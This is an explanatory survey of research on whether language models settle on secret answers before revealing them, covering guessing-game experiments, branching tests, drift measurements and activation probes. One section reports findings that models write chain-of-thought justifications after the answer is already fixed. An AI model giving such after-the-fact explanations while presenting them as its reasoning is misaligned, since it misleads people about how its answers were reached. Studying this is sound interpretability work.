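# Do language models settle on an answer before they write it, or work it out when asked?

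## What a language model can carry from one word to the next

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and write their replies one word, or piece of a word, at a time. People often ask them to do things that seem to need a private memory, such as think of a number or reach a verdict before explaining it. The chatbot replies that it has done so, but the reply alone doesn't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to the number or the verdict at that moment.

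A well-known argument that a language model carries nothing from one word to the next comes from the game of twenty questions. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a person who asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess the object with yes/no questions. The person gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. When the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. A player who had picked an object at the start would name the same one both times.

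On this account, the possible objects exist in "superposition" before the reveal. Many objects fit the answers so far, each with some probability, and every new answer rules some out. Shanahan and colleagues apply the same picture to the character that a chatbot plays. The model generates a distribution over characters that would fit the conversation, rather than committing to one well-defined role in advance, and this distribution narrows as the conversation goes on. They compare the model to an actor who improvises rather than one who has studied a part.

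Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network explicitly represents any of these characters. Stafford, in *"Yes, and" mode*, retells the game and concludes that it makes no sense to ask what the model is thinking of, because no correct answer exists until the end. The regeneration test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Differing reveals show that the conversation up to that point had left more than one object open, but matching reveals show very little, for reasons given below. Shanahan and colleagues also give no count of how often the object changes, and they point out that a chatbot could easily play properly by writing the object down in a monologue hidden from the user.

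### One step of generation

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how a model produces each one. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token. A selection rule then picks one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats.

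The rule for selecting each token is outside the network. It can always take the token with the highest score, which engineers call "temperature 0", or it can turn the scores into probabilities and draw a token at random, which is called sampling. Apart from rounding errors, this draw is the only source of randomness, and the network receives the result only as a token in the text. If the draw picks "DONE" and would have done so in nearly every other run, the network has received almost no random information.

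A model's internal state is its activations, all the numbers the network computes from the text so far. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, every token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the vector and adds its result back in, where it stays unless a later layer removes it. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, a single fixed matrix can convert it into scores for the next token. The vector has hundreds or even tens of thousands of dimensions, so in the layers between, it has plenty of room for information beyond the current word and the next one.

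Attention moves information between positions. A layer computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from the residual stream at each position j, and a query q at the position now being processed. It scales the match between q and each key, then normalises the results into weights αⱼ that add up to 1. The layer then adds a transformed version of the weighted sum Σ αⱼvⱼ to the current position's residual stream. The state at a position depends only on the text up to that position, so when a question comes later, the model can use what it computed at earlier words but can't change it.

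Recomputing every key and value at every step would be slow, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. Through this cache, a model carries forward something besides words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", their readout of the middle layers showed "nine" and then, some layers later, "seven", though neither number appeared in the output.

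### Why the text still fixes the state

The cache can't hold hidden information that is independent of the text. With the network's weights fixed, the text determines the residual stream, which in turn determines the keys and values. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this in six small models by generating 30 tokens with the cache and then without it, recomputing everything. When the top-scoring token was chosen each time, the two outputs matched token for token.

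Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard transformers two different texts almost surely produce different final states. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two texts that produced the same state, and they wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations. So the state contains all the information in the text and nothing that the text does not determine. It can still contain results that nobody has written down, like the seven above, which a reader would have to work out.

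*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard. Their memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can only read the board and add one word. The analogy is right that the next step needs only the words, since the network can rebuild everything in the cache from them. But the model doesn't start afresh each time, although the analogy is easily read that way, and this matters for secret choices. The person loses their earlier mental arithmetic, while a transformer reprocessing a text rebuilds the same vectors at the same earlier positions. A result it computed at word 20 is there again at word 20 and can be used at word 50.

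Rounding is the one practical exception to "same text, same state". Computers add long lists of numbers with small errors that depend on the order of addition, and on a shared server that order can change with the number of other users. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked a model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once the software kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 completions matched. Rounding can therefore change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely, and a careful experiment has to control for it, but it is unlikely to be how a model picks a secret.

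### Four ways to arrive at an answer

Suppose a model gives an answer late in a conversation. At least four different histories could lie behind it.

The network may have computed the answer early, kept it in the activations at some earlier position, and read it from there when the question came. This is a commitment if the early state fixed which answer the model would give, however the question was later worded. The architecture permits this, and some models do something close to it when they settle on a rhyme word before writing the line that ends in it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also reports evidence that models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations and tell them apart from text they have read.

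The network may instead have computed nothing in advance and worked the answer out from the text when asked, which is called regeneration. If a conversation mentions a trip to Lyon and the user later asks for the country's capital, a model can derive "Paris" then, and will do so every time, because the text allows no other answer. From outside, this looks exactly like a stored answer, so a unanimous set of reveals is only weak evidence that the answer was stored.

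In a game of twenty questions, the model may settle on an answer more gradually. The text at first permits many answers, and each later exchange removes some. If the user asks "Is it alive?" and the model says "no", cats and oak trees are ruled out. By question fifteen the model may have one strong favourite, but that depends as much on the user's questions as on anything in the model's first reply, so it would be misleading to look for a single moment of choice.

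Finally, the scores may not decisively favour any answer, even at the token that names it, so the random draw determines which one the model gives. Until that draw, there are only probabilities, and no fact about which answer the model will give. The chosen answer then becomes part of the text and influences every later state. The model will usually answer a follow-up question consistently, which can make it seem to have settled on the answer earlier than it did.

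Real cases mix these possibilities. A model may store a weak preference early and refine it as the conversation goes on, while the last step still depends on chance.

### A number from 1 to 10

Shkolnikov gives a simpler example than twenty questions. A user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", which it does. Some turns later the user asks which number it chose, and the model answers "7".

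Suppose we run the game a hundred times, with temperature 0 up to the final question and random sampling for the final answer. If the model then gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 3 a probability of 0.2, about sixty runs will end in 7 and twenty in 3. All hundred runs had exactly the same text before the final answer, and so the same internal state. The different answers therefore come from the final random draw, not from some runs having held a 7 and others a 3.

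This argument rules out run-specific commitments, meaning those that differ between two such runs, and it doesn't require looking inside the network. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of inferring an earlier choice from a later report of one "deferred commitment". The inference still fails if the temperature is also set to 0 for the last answer. The model would then give the same number every time, but it would compute that number from a text that now includes the question, so it may not have chosen the number until it was asked.

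The argument doesn't rule out that every run held the same number, though. A strong shared favourite is likely, because models are bad at picking numbers at random. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, collected 75,600 answers from six models and found them heavily skewed. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact distribution for a fixed prompt, without sampling, by adding up the probabilities that a model assigns to the ways of writing each number. For the range 1 to 10, the top answer was 7 in 28 of the 33 combinations of chat-trained model and prompt format. For 1 to 30, one small model from Google's Gemma family put practically all its probability on 17.

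A model like that would reveal 17 in every rerun and appear to remember it perfectly. Ansari asked for the number directly, with no secret or delay, so these figures show how strong a default can be, not what a model stores after "DONE". In both runs of the example, the activations might already contain a preference for 7, or the model might form one only when the question arrives. Experiments with guessing games try to distinguish these possibilities. If the 7 was there all along, it would be an unusual secret, because anyone with a copy of the model and the prompt could compute it.

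The argument also allows a model to choose different numbers in different conversations, because it applies only to runs with identical text, and ordinary chats differ from their first sentence. A model could in principle settle on 4 for a user who opened with a joke and on 8 for one who did not. The argument also stops applying if the model writes private reasoning before "DONE". If it samples "let's take 4" in that reasoning, those words become part of the text, and later steps can look them up as long as the system keeps them there.

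### Two meanings of "post hoc"

Writers on this subject use "post hoc" in two nearly opposite senses. In the twenty-questions argument, calling the model's answer post hoc means claiming that the model had not settled on an object before it named one at the end.

Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers call this reasoning post hoc when the model commits to an answer first and explains it afterward. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a pattern in which something fixes the conclusion early and the model then writes a justification for it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could read a model's final answer from its activations before the reasoning began.

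A single conversation can contain both a late choice and a late explanation. A model may write "DONE" before it has picked a number, then draw 7 at random, and come up with a reason only when the user asks why it chose 7. So evidence that models often rationalise does not show that they had made their secret choices in advance. Nor can we conclude that written reasoning produces the answer just because secret choices are often illusory. Below, "post hoc reasoning" means an explanation that came after the answer was settled.

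### Reading and changing the internal state

Rerunning a conversation from a chosen point shows only the network's outputs. To find out whether an answer was there early, researchers have to look inside the network, and most use some combination of three methods.

Probing means training a simple classifier, the probe, to read a piece of information from a model's activations, such as the answer the model will later give. A probe that works on new examples shows that the information is available at the position and layer it reads from, but the model may never use it.

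Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. If the output changes to match the other run's, the patched activation carried information that the output depends on.

Steering pushes a model's output one way by adding a chosen direction to its activations, such as the direction that separates "yes" answers from "no" answers. If the output shifts as intended, that direction can influence the answer, but a strong enough push may also create a preference that the model did not have.

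Some researchers go further and draw an attribution graph, a map of which internal features contributed to an output and through which others.

In an experiment reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon, one token before the answer, their readout showed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the internal direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", leaving the rest of the activation alone, the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model's answer depends on an internal representation of the sport. But because the researchers took the reading at the colon and made the swap at every position, the experiment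 doesn't show whether "Soccer" was already represented when the model finished reading the instruction to think of a sport.

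## Testing whether a secret choice was ever made

Shanahan and colleagues regenerate only the reveal at the end of the game. A stronger test goes back to the moment of the supposed choice, just after "okay, I've thought of one", and asks different questions from there. A researcher can do this with a language model by copying the text up to that point, but can't return a person to an earlier moment.

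The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the text up to the point where the model has supposedly chosen. The researcher can write the model's "DONE" into the conversation by hand, or generate it once and reuse it.
2. Make several copies of that text and add a different question to each, such as "Is it 3?", "Is it even?" or "Which number did you choose?". Nothing from one copy enters another.
3. Record the answers. If the software exposes the model's scores, read off the probability of each possible answer. Otherwise, sample the answer many times and count.
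4. Repeat everything with a text that states the choice, so that the model certainly has something to report.

If the model chose a number before the branches separated, its answers in all of them should be consistent with that one number. Without the control in step 4, the results are hard to interpret, because models also contradict themselves for other reasons, such as misjudging a question or tending to answer "yes".

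*There is no one there*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a very simple version of this test, devised by Gunnar Zarncke. A Mistral model running at temperature 0 was told to choose a whole number from 1 to 100. It then claimed that its number was above fifty in one branch of the conversation, but fifty or below in another branch that opened with a different question. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved the same way.

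The two answers can't both be true of one number, but that doesn't quite show that the model hadn't chosen one. A model that had chosen 37 could give the same answers if it tended to agree with whatever it was asked. One could test this by writing 37 into the text, asking the same two questions, and checking whether the answers still contradict each other.

A reader of the post raised two other possibilities. At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so the model might be able to store a number but have no way of picking one. Or it might store a number only in a late layer. A layer's attention reads what earlier positions held at that same depth, so if a number first appears in layer 50 of 60, only the last ten layers can use it to answer a later question. Those layers could be enough to name the number but not to work out whether it is above fifty. The reader suggests also asking for the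 number directly. But at temperature 0 the model will give the same number every time, whether or not it stored one, so the researcher would have to vary the wording of that question too.

### Adding up the "yes" answers

Asking about every candidate separately gives a test with a definite numerical prediction. Say a player picks a number X from 1 to 10, and over many fresh games picks k with probability pₖ. An honest player who has already picked says "yes" to "Is it k?" exactly when X = k. So

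P(yes | "Is it k?") = pₖ, and p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ = 1,

because X always has exactly one value. The player's habits make no difference. Someone who always picks 7 has one probability of 1 and nine of 0, while someone who picks evenly has ten of 0.1.

The argument requires the player to choose before hearing the question, because only then is pₖ the same in all ten branches. If the player waits to hear the question, the ten probabilities can vary independently, and their sum can be anything from 0, for a player who always says "no", to 10, for one who always says "yes".

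Researchers ran this test on 17 models, with 200 trials for each question, in work first posted in 2025 and revised in January 2026. Most of the GPT models scored 0. They accepted the instruction to think of a number, then answered "no" when asked about each possible number. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085. This is compatible with 1, because the standard error of the sum is √(10 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 0.07, if the model's "yes" answers are spread evenly over the ten numbers. The researchers conclude from this and two further experiments that language models hold no persistent hidden choice and instead produce a plausible answer when asked.

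A score of 0 rules out a model that has chosen a number and answers honestly, but it is weaker evidence that the model has no number. Most guesses in a guessing game are wrong, so "no" is the most likely reply to each one. A model that answers from this pattern will say "no" ten times, whether or not its activations encode a chosen number.

A score near 1 doesn't prove that the model made a choice either. A model that chose nothing could still answer "yes" to each of ten possible guesses with probability 0.1, because guesses succeed about that often in the games in its training data, and those probabilities would sum to exactly 1.

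The rule has a further problem when applied to language models. If the text before the question is identical in all 200 trials, a model that held a number would have to say "yes" to that number every time and "no" to the others every time. Ten "yes" rates of 10% can't come from a number held in advance, even though they add up to 100%, so the separate rates are more informative than their sum. Even a rate of 100% for one number and 0% for the other nine could come from a strong favourite that the model works out afresh in each trial.

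A comment on *There is no one there* proposes a stricter check of whether a single distribution over numbers could explain the answers in every branch. The sum rule is a special case. If the model holds a number from 1 to 10, then its rate of "yes" to "Is it even?" must equal p₂ + p₄ + p₆ + p₈ + p₁₀, and its "yes" rates for "Is it even?" and "Is it odd?" must add up to 1. A model that says "yes" to each of them 60% of the time fails, even if its "yes" rates for guesses of individual numbers add up to 1. The check catches a model that has only learned how often guesses succeed, but not one that computes the same favourite number, or the same distribution, each time.

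### How much of the failure is missing memory?

The same researchers also tested longer games, including a yes-no game in which a model says it has thought of an object and then answers a series of questions about it. After each answer, the researchers work out which possibilities still fit everything the model has said. If none are left, the model has contradicted itself. GPT-4o finished only 13.5% of its trials without a contradiction. The researchers attribute such failures to the lack of a persistent hidden state, which means the object can change as the questions accumulate.

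In another version of the test, the prompt named the object at every step, so GPT-4o didn't have to remember it. The model still finished only 21% of trials without a contradiction. Naming the object lowered the failure rate from 86.5% to 79%. If missing memory had been the main problem, the failure rate should have fallen much further.

A model can contradict itself in this game even when the object is in plain view. "Boat" covers both canoes and ferries, so a model can give incompatible answers about a boat's size without switching to another word. A longer game also makes at least one mistake more likely. If a model answers each question compatibly with the earlier ones 98% of the time, it gets through 80 questions without a contradiction in only about 20% of games. A contradiction in a long game is therefore poor evidence about whether the model chose anything at the start.

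The third experiment is a number trick of the kind that stage mentalists use. The user asks the model to think of four integers in order, then tells it step by step how to rearrange and discard them. At one point the model sets a number aside. At the end only one number is left, and it always equals the one set aside.

It helps to see the trick work. Take 4, 8, 1, 6 and repeat them:

- The row is now 4 8 1 6 4 8 1 6. Move the first two numbers to the end, which gives 1 6 4 8 1 6 4 8.
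- Insert the first three somewhere in the middle, for example 8 1 1 6 4 6 4 8. The row now begins and ends with the same number.
- Set the first number, 8, aside. The other 8 stays at the end of the row while the next instructions rearrange the middle and discard up to three numbers from the front.
- The last steps cycle through what remains and delete every second number, in a pattern that always spares the hidden match. Here only the 8 survives.

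The user then asks for both the surviving number and the one set aside, and the model passes if they are equal. Across 150 trials per model without written reasoning, most models almost never passed. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0, DeepSeek-V3 scored 2.7%, and the largest Llama 3.1 model scored highest at 26%. Instead of answering, GPT-4.1 often replied that the prompt contained no actual numbers.

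When ordinary models wrote out their reasoning, most of their scores rose to between 17% and 33%. Models trained to reason at length did better, though unevenly. DeepSeek-R1 passed all 150 trials, o3-mini passed 97%, and o4-mini passed 36%. The researchers think this supports their conclusion, because the models can do the task once they write the numbers down.

An ordinary model that fails at least two thirds of the time even with the numbers written out evidently has trouble with the steps themselves, so missing memory can't be the only reason it fails without writing.

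A model can pass without having made an early choice. The conversation contains no numbers until the final question, so a reasoning model can regenerate the answer at that point by picking any four numbers, running through all the steps and reporting a matching pair. It can also skip the steps, name any number as the survivor and repeat it as the one set aside. The researchers also found that 7 made up about two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini, so a shared favourite may account for some of the passes.

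### Secret targets that seem to drift

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, use branching to track a supposed choice throughout a game. One model, the proposer, sees ten numbers labelled 0 to 9 and has to pick one secretly. Another model tries to identify it with yes/no questions. After each turn, the researchers copy the conversation so far and, in the copy, ask the proposer for the label of its secret number. They then discard the copy, so the question doesn't affect the main game.

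Their main measure is the drift rate, the number of times the reported target changes divided by the number of turns. Where a model's interface allows it, they also compare the probabilities over the ten indices from one turn to the next, using the KL divergence, D(Pₜ‖Pₜ₋₁) = Σ Pₜ(k) log[Pₜ(k)/Pₜ₋₁(k)], which is zero when the probabilities haven't changed. Nearly all the proposers ran at temperature 0, so their drift can't come from random sampling of replies. The exceptions included the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose interface didn't permit that setting.

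In the number game, the reported target changed on 17% of turns for ByteDance's Seed-1.6, 38% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 43% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning. The rates were mostly lower in a second version that used named things instead of numbers, including 12% for Claude and 23% for GPT-4o. Under almost every condition, at least 94% of games contained at least one change.

Models that reason before answering didn't hold steadier targets overall. DeepSeek's drift rate in the number game rose from 38% to 54% with reasoning, and Seed's from 17% to 29%, while Claude's fell from 100% to 71%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models may overthink a simple task. A simpler explanation may be that the models lost access to their earlier reasoning. Standard chat interfaces discard it after each turn, as Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*,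 which forks games of Hangman in much the same way. If that happened here, a number the model had written in its private reasoning on turn one would have been gone by turn two.

Luo and colleagues describe this as an internal belief moving away from the original target. In the number game, for example, GPT-4o never visibly contradicted itself, yet its reported target changed on more than 40% of turns. They interpret this as the model repeatedly and secretly switching between targets that fit its answers.

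But a model with no target would look the same. Suppose the model, if asked for its number, would be most likely to say 21, and almost as likely to say 84. The other player asks whether the number is even, and the model says "yes". That rules out 21, so in the next branch the model reports 84. A player who had chosen 21 would have had to say "no", but a model that hasn't chosen a number can say "yes" because its answers only have to be consistent with each other. The reported number then changes from 21 to 84 without any change of target.

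### Training a model to report the same target

Luo and colleagues also tried to reduce drift by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B model on 1,009 games without visible contradictions. They applied cross-entropy, the standard loss for teaching a model to reproduce given answers, to the answers in the branches. They also used a KL penalty, D(Pₜ‖P₀), which grows as the probabilities at turn t move away from those in the first branch.

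| Training | Turns on which the reported target changed | Games with a visible contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy only | 31.6% | 14.3% |
| KL penalty only | 14.0% | 100% |
| Both | 14.5% | 95.2% |

The figures in the last column are best read as rates of contradiction. The printed formula would count games without a contradiction, but the paper marks lower figures as better and discusses them as violations.

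On that reading, the KL penalty cut drift by more than half, but every game still contained a contradiction. The fine-tuned model had learned to name its target more consistently when asked, but its ordinary answers did not follow that target. To be useful in a game, a secret choice has to determine the "yes" and "no" answers as well as the final reveal. The penalty trained the model directly on the measured quantity, so it is perhaps unsurprising that drift fell without any improvement in play.

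Cross-entropy had nearly the opposite effect. Visible contradictions fell to 14%, but the reported target changed almost as often as before. So a model can learn to play consistently without settling on a target. It can also learn to report a fairly steady target while contradicting itself during the game.

### Comparing with a choice that exists

Shkolnikov objects to calling these changes drift. An answer shows only what the model favours after reading the question, so it may reflect deferred commitment (choosing only when asked) rather than an earlier choice. If the model made no choice on turn one, a different answer on turn three isn't a change of mind.

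Running the same game with and without a real choice would test this objection. Shkolnikov did this in September 2026 with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B from Google and Qwen 3.6 27B from Alibaba. The user lists ten numbers, indexed 0 to 9, and tells the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Five yes/no questions follow. The experimenter's software writes "DONE" and the five answers into the conversation, so the text is identical in every game.

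The software saves the model's state before the questions, after each of the first four, and at the end. From each saved state, it opens separate branches and asks which option the model chose. It reads the probability of every index directly from the scores, without sampling. It uses eight neutral wordings of the question to guard against answers that depend on a particular phrase.

When the instructions didn't supply a secret choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. In the control, the instructions at the top of the conversation also stated that the secret choice was index 8, and both models gave that index about 99.9% of their answer probability. When asked for the number itself instead of its index, they got it right in all 160 cases.

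Shkolnikov then repeated the drift measurement. The reported target changed much as it had for Luo and colleagues when no choice was supplied, but the drift rate was close to zero when one was. So the questions in between don't themselves change a model's answers, and the branching method can detect a choice when there is one.

Two of the five yes/no questions gradually narrow the options until only index 8 fits, and the other three exclude nothing. In an example sequence from the game without a supplied choice, successive branches give 3, 7, 1 and finally 8. A model that simply follows the conversation should end at 8, so counting the last change as instability would penalise a correct deduction.

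The wording of the question matters too. Luo and colleagues had told the proposer in advance that when a particular phrase appeared, it should ignore all its other instructions and give the index. Shkolnikov tested this kind of override and, after correcting an error in an earlier analysis, found that it changed the answers mainly when no choice had been supplied. This is expected, since a real commitment shouldn't depend on how the question is worded.

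In another variant, the model sampled a choice and the software put the result into the conversation. The model favoured that choice in about 99% of later branches. When asked why it had picked an option, it justified whichever one it had drawn. If the prompt had supplied a reason in advance, such as the index being even, the model gave that reason instead.

Shkolnikov concludes that the models "retained one reliably when it actually existed", but the control supports this only for choices that appear in the text. The statement that the choice was index 8 stayed in the conversation throughout, so the model could look it up whenever someone asked, which any competent model should be able to do. No condition put a choice only in the model's activations, so the control doesn't show whether a model could silently pick an option, keep it there and report it five questions later.

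### Choices that the text determines

If the text is identical across runs, the model's choice can't differ between them, but the model could still settle on the same option every time because of something in the prompt, such as the order of the list.

The spread of answers in the ten-option experiment also counts against this possibility. If the state at "DONE" had already fixed option 3, and the model reported it honestly, nearly all the probability should have gone to 3 under every wording. The state could still have held a weaker preference that made option 3 more likely without fixing it. The result might not hold for prompts with a very strong favourite, because the branches would agree whether or not the model had stored it.

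A researcher can shuffle the list or add an irrelevant opening sentence and see whether the model's favoured answer changes. This shows what the answer depends on, but not when the model worked it out, because the model can use the order of the list whether it computes the answer early or late.

Some evidence about timing comes from a different task, in which the text gives the model a real decision to make. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studies models that receive two conflicting documents and answer from one without saying which. The paper looks for a direction in the model's activations that separates answers based on one document from those based on the other. It scores the direction by AUROC, the probability that the direction ranks a random case of one type above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

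The score was 0.994 in a Qwen model and 0.980 in a Gemma model. When the researchers swapped the order of the documents, the readout followed the document the model answered from, not its place in the prompt. So an unannounced choice can be very easy to read from activations. But these scores come from the part of the response where the model is producing its answer. In Qwen, readouts at the end of the prompt and at the start of the response were much weaker. The model may have decided late, or it may have decided while reading and stored the result in a form that this readout couldn't detect.

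## Using probes to look for an answer before it is written

In *Hidden Commitment*, a model's choice between two documents was easy to read from its activations while it was answering, but much harder at the end of the prompt. Researchers can probe a model at any point before its answer appears. Whether a successful early reading means the model had already settled on the answer depends on how they trained the probe and what they compare it with.

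### Building a probe

Suppose a model is about to write a short story, and a researcher wants to know whether its activations already indicate which animal will appear in it.

1. Choose a position before the animal is named, such as the last token of the prompt, and a layer. The best layer is usually unknown, so researchers try many.
2. Save the activations there for thousands of prompts, let the model write each story, and label each saved vector with the animal the model went on to write.
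3. Train the probe on one part of the data, use a second part to pick the layer, and measure accuracy on a third. If the same data served for picking and measuring, the best of thirty layers would look good partly by luck.
4. Compare the probe with predictors that never see the activations. One always names the commonest animal, and another learns to predict the animal from the words of the prompt.

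A linear probe gives each possible answer k a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ. For an activation vector h, it computes the score wₖ·h + bₖ and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(k | h) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ).

If the scores for dog, rabbit, owl and fox are 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

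Suppose that in 1,000 held-out stories the model writes about a dog 400 times, a rabbit 300 times, an owl 200 times and a fox 100 times, and the probe is right in 620 cases, or 62%. Random guessing among the four animals would get 25%, and always answering "dog" would get 40%. A classifier that sees only the words of the prompt might get 58%, because a story that opens in a kennel will probably contain a dog. The probe's access to the activations would then add only four percentage points over that classifier. Each of those two scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

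This matters a great deal for secret numbers. A probe trained on the small Gemma model that put nearly all its probability on 17 would look almost perfect, but a probe that always predicted 17, regardless of the activations, would do just as well.

Identical text gives identical activations, so a researcher who probes a model at "DONE" has to vary the text, for example by shuffling the list of options. If the model then samples its answer and the most likely option has a probability of 0.6, even a perfect probe will be right only 60% of the time on that prompt.

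### Reading the word after next

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to read further ahead than the next token. The study used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New" and then "York". The researchers tried to predict "York" from the vector at "in", before the model had written either word. They trained linear probes on 100,000 positions in ordinary text and tested them on 1,000 others.

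At a middle layer, the linear probes correctly predicted the token after next about 25% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of which token tends to follow which. The researchers also put the vector into a second run of GPT-J, on an unrelated prompt they had optimised for this purpose, and let that run continue. This method was right over 48% of the time.

The 48% is less striking given that, by the paper's formulas, the second run also receives the true intervening token, so it already has "New" as input when it predicts "York". A fairer baseline would give the model the optimised prompt and "New" but not the vector. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 26% where the model was least confident about the next token and 95% where it was most confident.

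A deeper problem is that the second run includes GPT-J's own later layers. If the vector represents only "the city where Madison Square Garden is", those layers can work out "York" from it. Success shows that the vector contains enough information to derive the word, but the original run may not have derived it yet.

Nikolaou and colleagues recovered the input text from a model's activations. A probe that did the same and then ran a copy of the model on that text would predict every temperature-0 answer perfectly, even if the original model had computed nothing in advance. Researchers should therefore measure how easily a probe can extract the answer, not just whether it can be extracted at all. They prefer linear probes because these can do little computation of their own.

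### Stored for later, or useful later by accident

A probe can find information about a later word for two different reasons, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes features for use in later tokens, even though they don't help with the next one. Breadcrumbs are features that the model needs for the next token and that also happen to help with later ones. For example, a model has to represent New York in some way to write "New", and the same representation then helps it write "York".

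A probe can't tell whether a model prepared information for later predictions or computed it for the current prediction and found it useful again later, since the probe can read the information in both cases. Wu and colleagues separated the two cases by changing how models learn. Training minimises a total loss ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ, where ℓⱼ measures the error in the prediction made at position j. The computation at an earlier position i affects ℓᵢ and, through attention, every later loss, so ordinary training adjusts the weights partly to make that computation useful for later predictions.

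The altered version, called myopic training, removes that part of the adjustment. A later position can still use whatever earlier positions computed, but training no longer adjusts the earlier computations to make them useful to it. A myopic model can therefore use breadcrumbs but isn't trained to pre-cache. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must have been important.

The first test used an artificial task in which preparing ahead helps. At each position n, a small two-layer model receives a random number xₙ, which it usually has to output unchanged. With probability p, it must instead output sin(10x) summed over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it does better to compute each sine when its number arrives.

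The ordinary model did this even when p was 0.01 and about 90% of the sines would never be needed. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. A linear probe also found sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary model's activations at position n. The probe couldn't have computed the sine itself, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship. Few probing experiments on language can rule out that possibility as clearly.

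The results for ordinary English were very different. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions reached only 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text, so most of what GPT-2 carried forward was breadcrumbs. In a second set of models, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size. The largest had only 2.8 billion parameters, and all the training passages were 64 tokens long, so today's models may well pre-cache far more.

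In the secret-number game, a number held at "DONE" would have to be pre-cached, because the model can write "DONE" without one. Wu and colleagues found some evidence that a model can do useful work at tokens with no content when they trained models to multiply numbers padded with zeros. Extra padding improved the ordinary model's accuracy, while the myopic model's accuracy on five-digit multiplication fell from 39% to 5%. But the ordinary model had trained on millions of multiplications in which the extra computation improved its answers. A chat model would learn to store a secret number only if something in its training rewarded doing so.

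A breadcrumb, meaning information computed for the current word that also helps with a later one, can determine that later word as firmly as information stored specifically for later use. The two differ in why the information is there. An average over many texts can't show whether the model had already settled on a particular answer.

### Predicting a whole response from its prompt

More recent work tries to read much more than the next few words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the activations from which a model produces the first token of its response. They used the base and chat versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tried to predict six traits:

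- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal introduced in a story
- the option chosen in a multiple-choice question after a short explanation
- whether the model's answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether the model would judge a factual statement correctly

The probes were small networks with one hidden layer. The researchers split the data into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and dropped stories that named the animal in the first two words. They also balanced the categories so that always guessing the most common one would do no better than chance. The probes beat random guessing on all four classification tasks, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the true values. The probes still beat chance when tested on a different dataset for the same task.

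This shows that the activations contain information about the response, but the comparison with random guessing doesn't show how much of that information a reader could get from the prompt alone. One multiple-choice question asks where someone might go to be among people, and the options include "populated areas" and "the desert". Another language model could guess the answer from the question, and the probe could succeed just because the answer is easy to predict. Dong and colleagues don't report how well another model can predict the responses from the prompts.

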